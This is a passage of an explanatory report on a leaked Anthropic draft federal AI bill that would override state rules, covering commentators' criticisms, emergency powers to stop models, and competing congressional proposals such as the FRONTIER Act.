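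The draft would override state rules, which could also remove the state penalties for breaking a framework. How legally binding a company's promises were would then depend on what the federal law put in place of those penalties. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Supporting the override would be consistent with that position only if Anthropic's own draft was strong.

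Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft to AFP, saying it would let the government block or deter dangerous uses of the most powerful models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it a "pretty reasonable" bill and gave the company some credit for proposing it. He thought the draft's terms for auditors were better in some respects than those in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that OpenAI backed, but that the draft was weaker overall because it gave the government much less power to write rules and to stop a model in an emergency.

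Like Wiblin, Bullock could see why a company might want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had recently faced this risk when the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Zvi Mowshowitz was less sympathetic. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he thought the draft suggested that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

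Wiblin proposed letting state attorneys general also ask the federal court to stop a model, so that one reluctant official could not keep a case from being heard. A judge would still be a check on political abuse, which answers much of Anthropic's worry. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but blamed poor communication, while Wiblin thought the main disagreement was about who should be able to stop a dangerous project.

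Other proposals would also trade federal duties for limits on the states. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a 269-page discussion draft. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, compared with a maximum of $1 million for an entire violation in California.

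Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early November, when Baker Botts described Anthropic's draft as one of several competing for lawmakers' attention.
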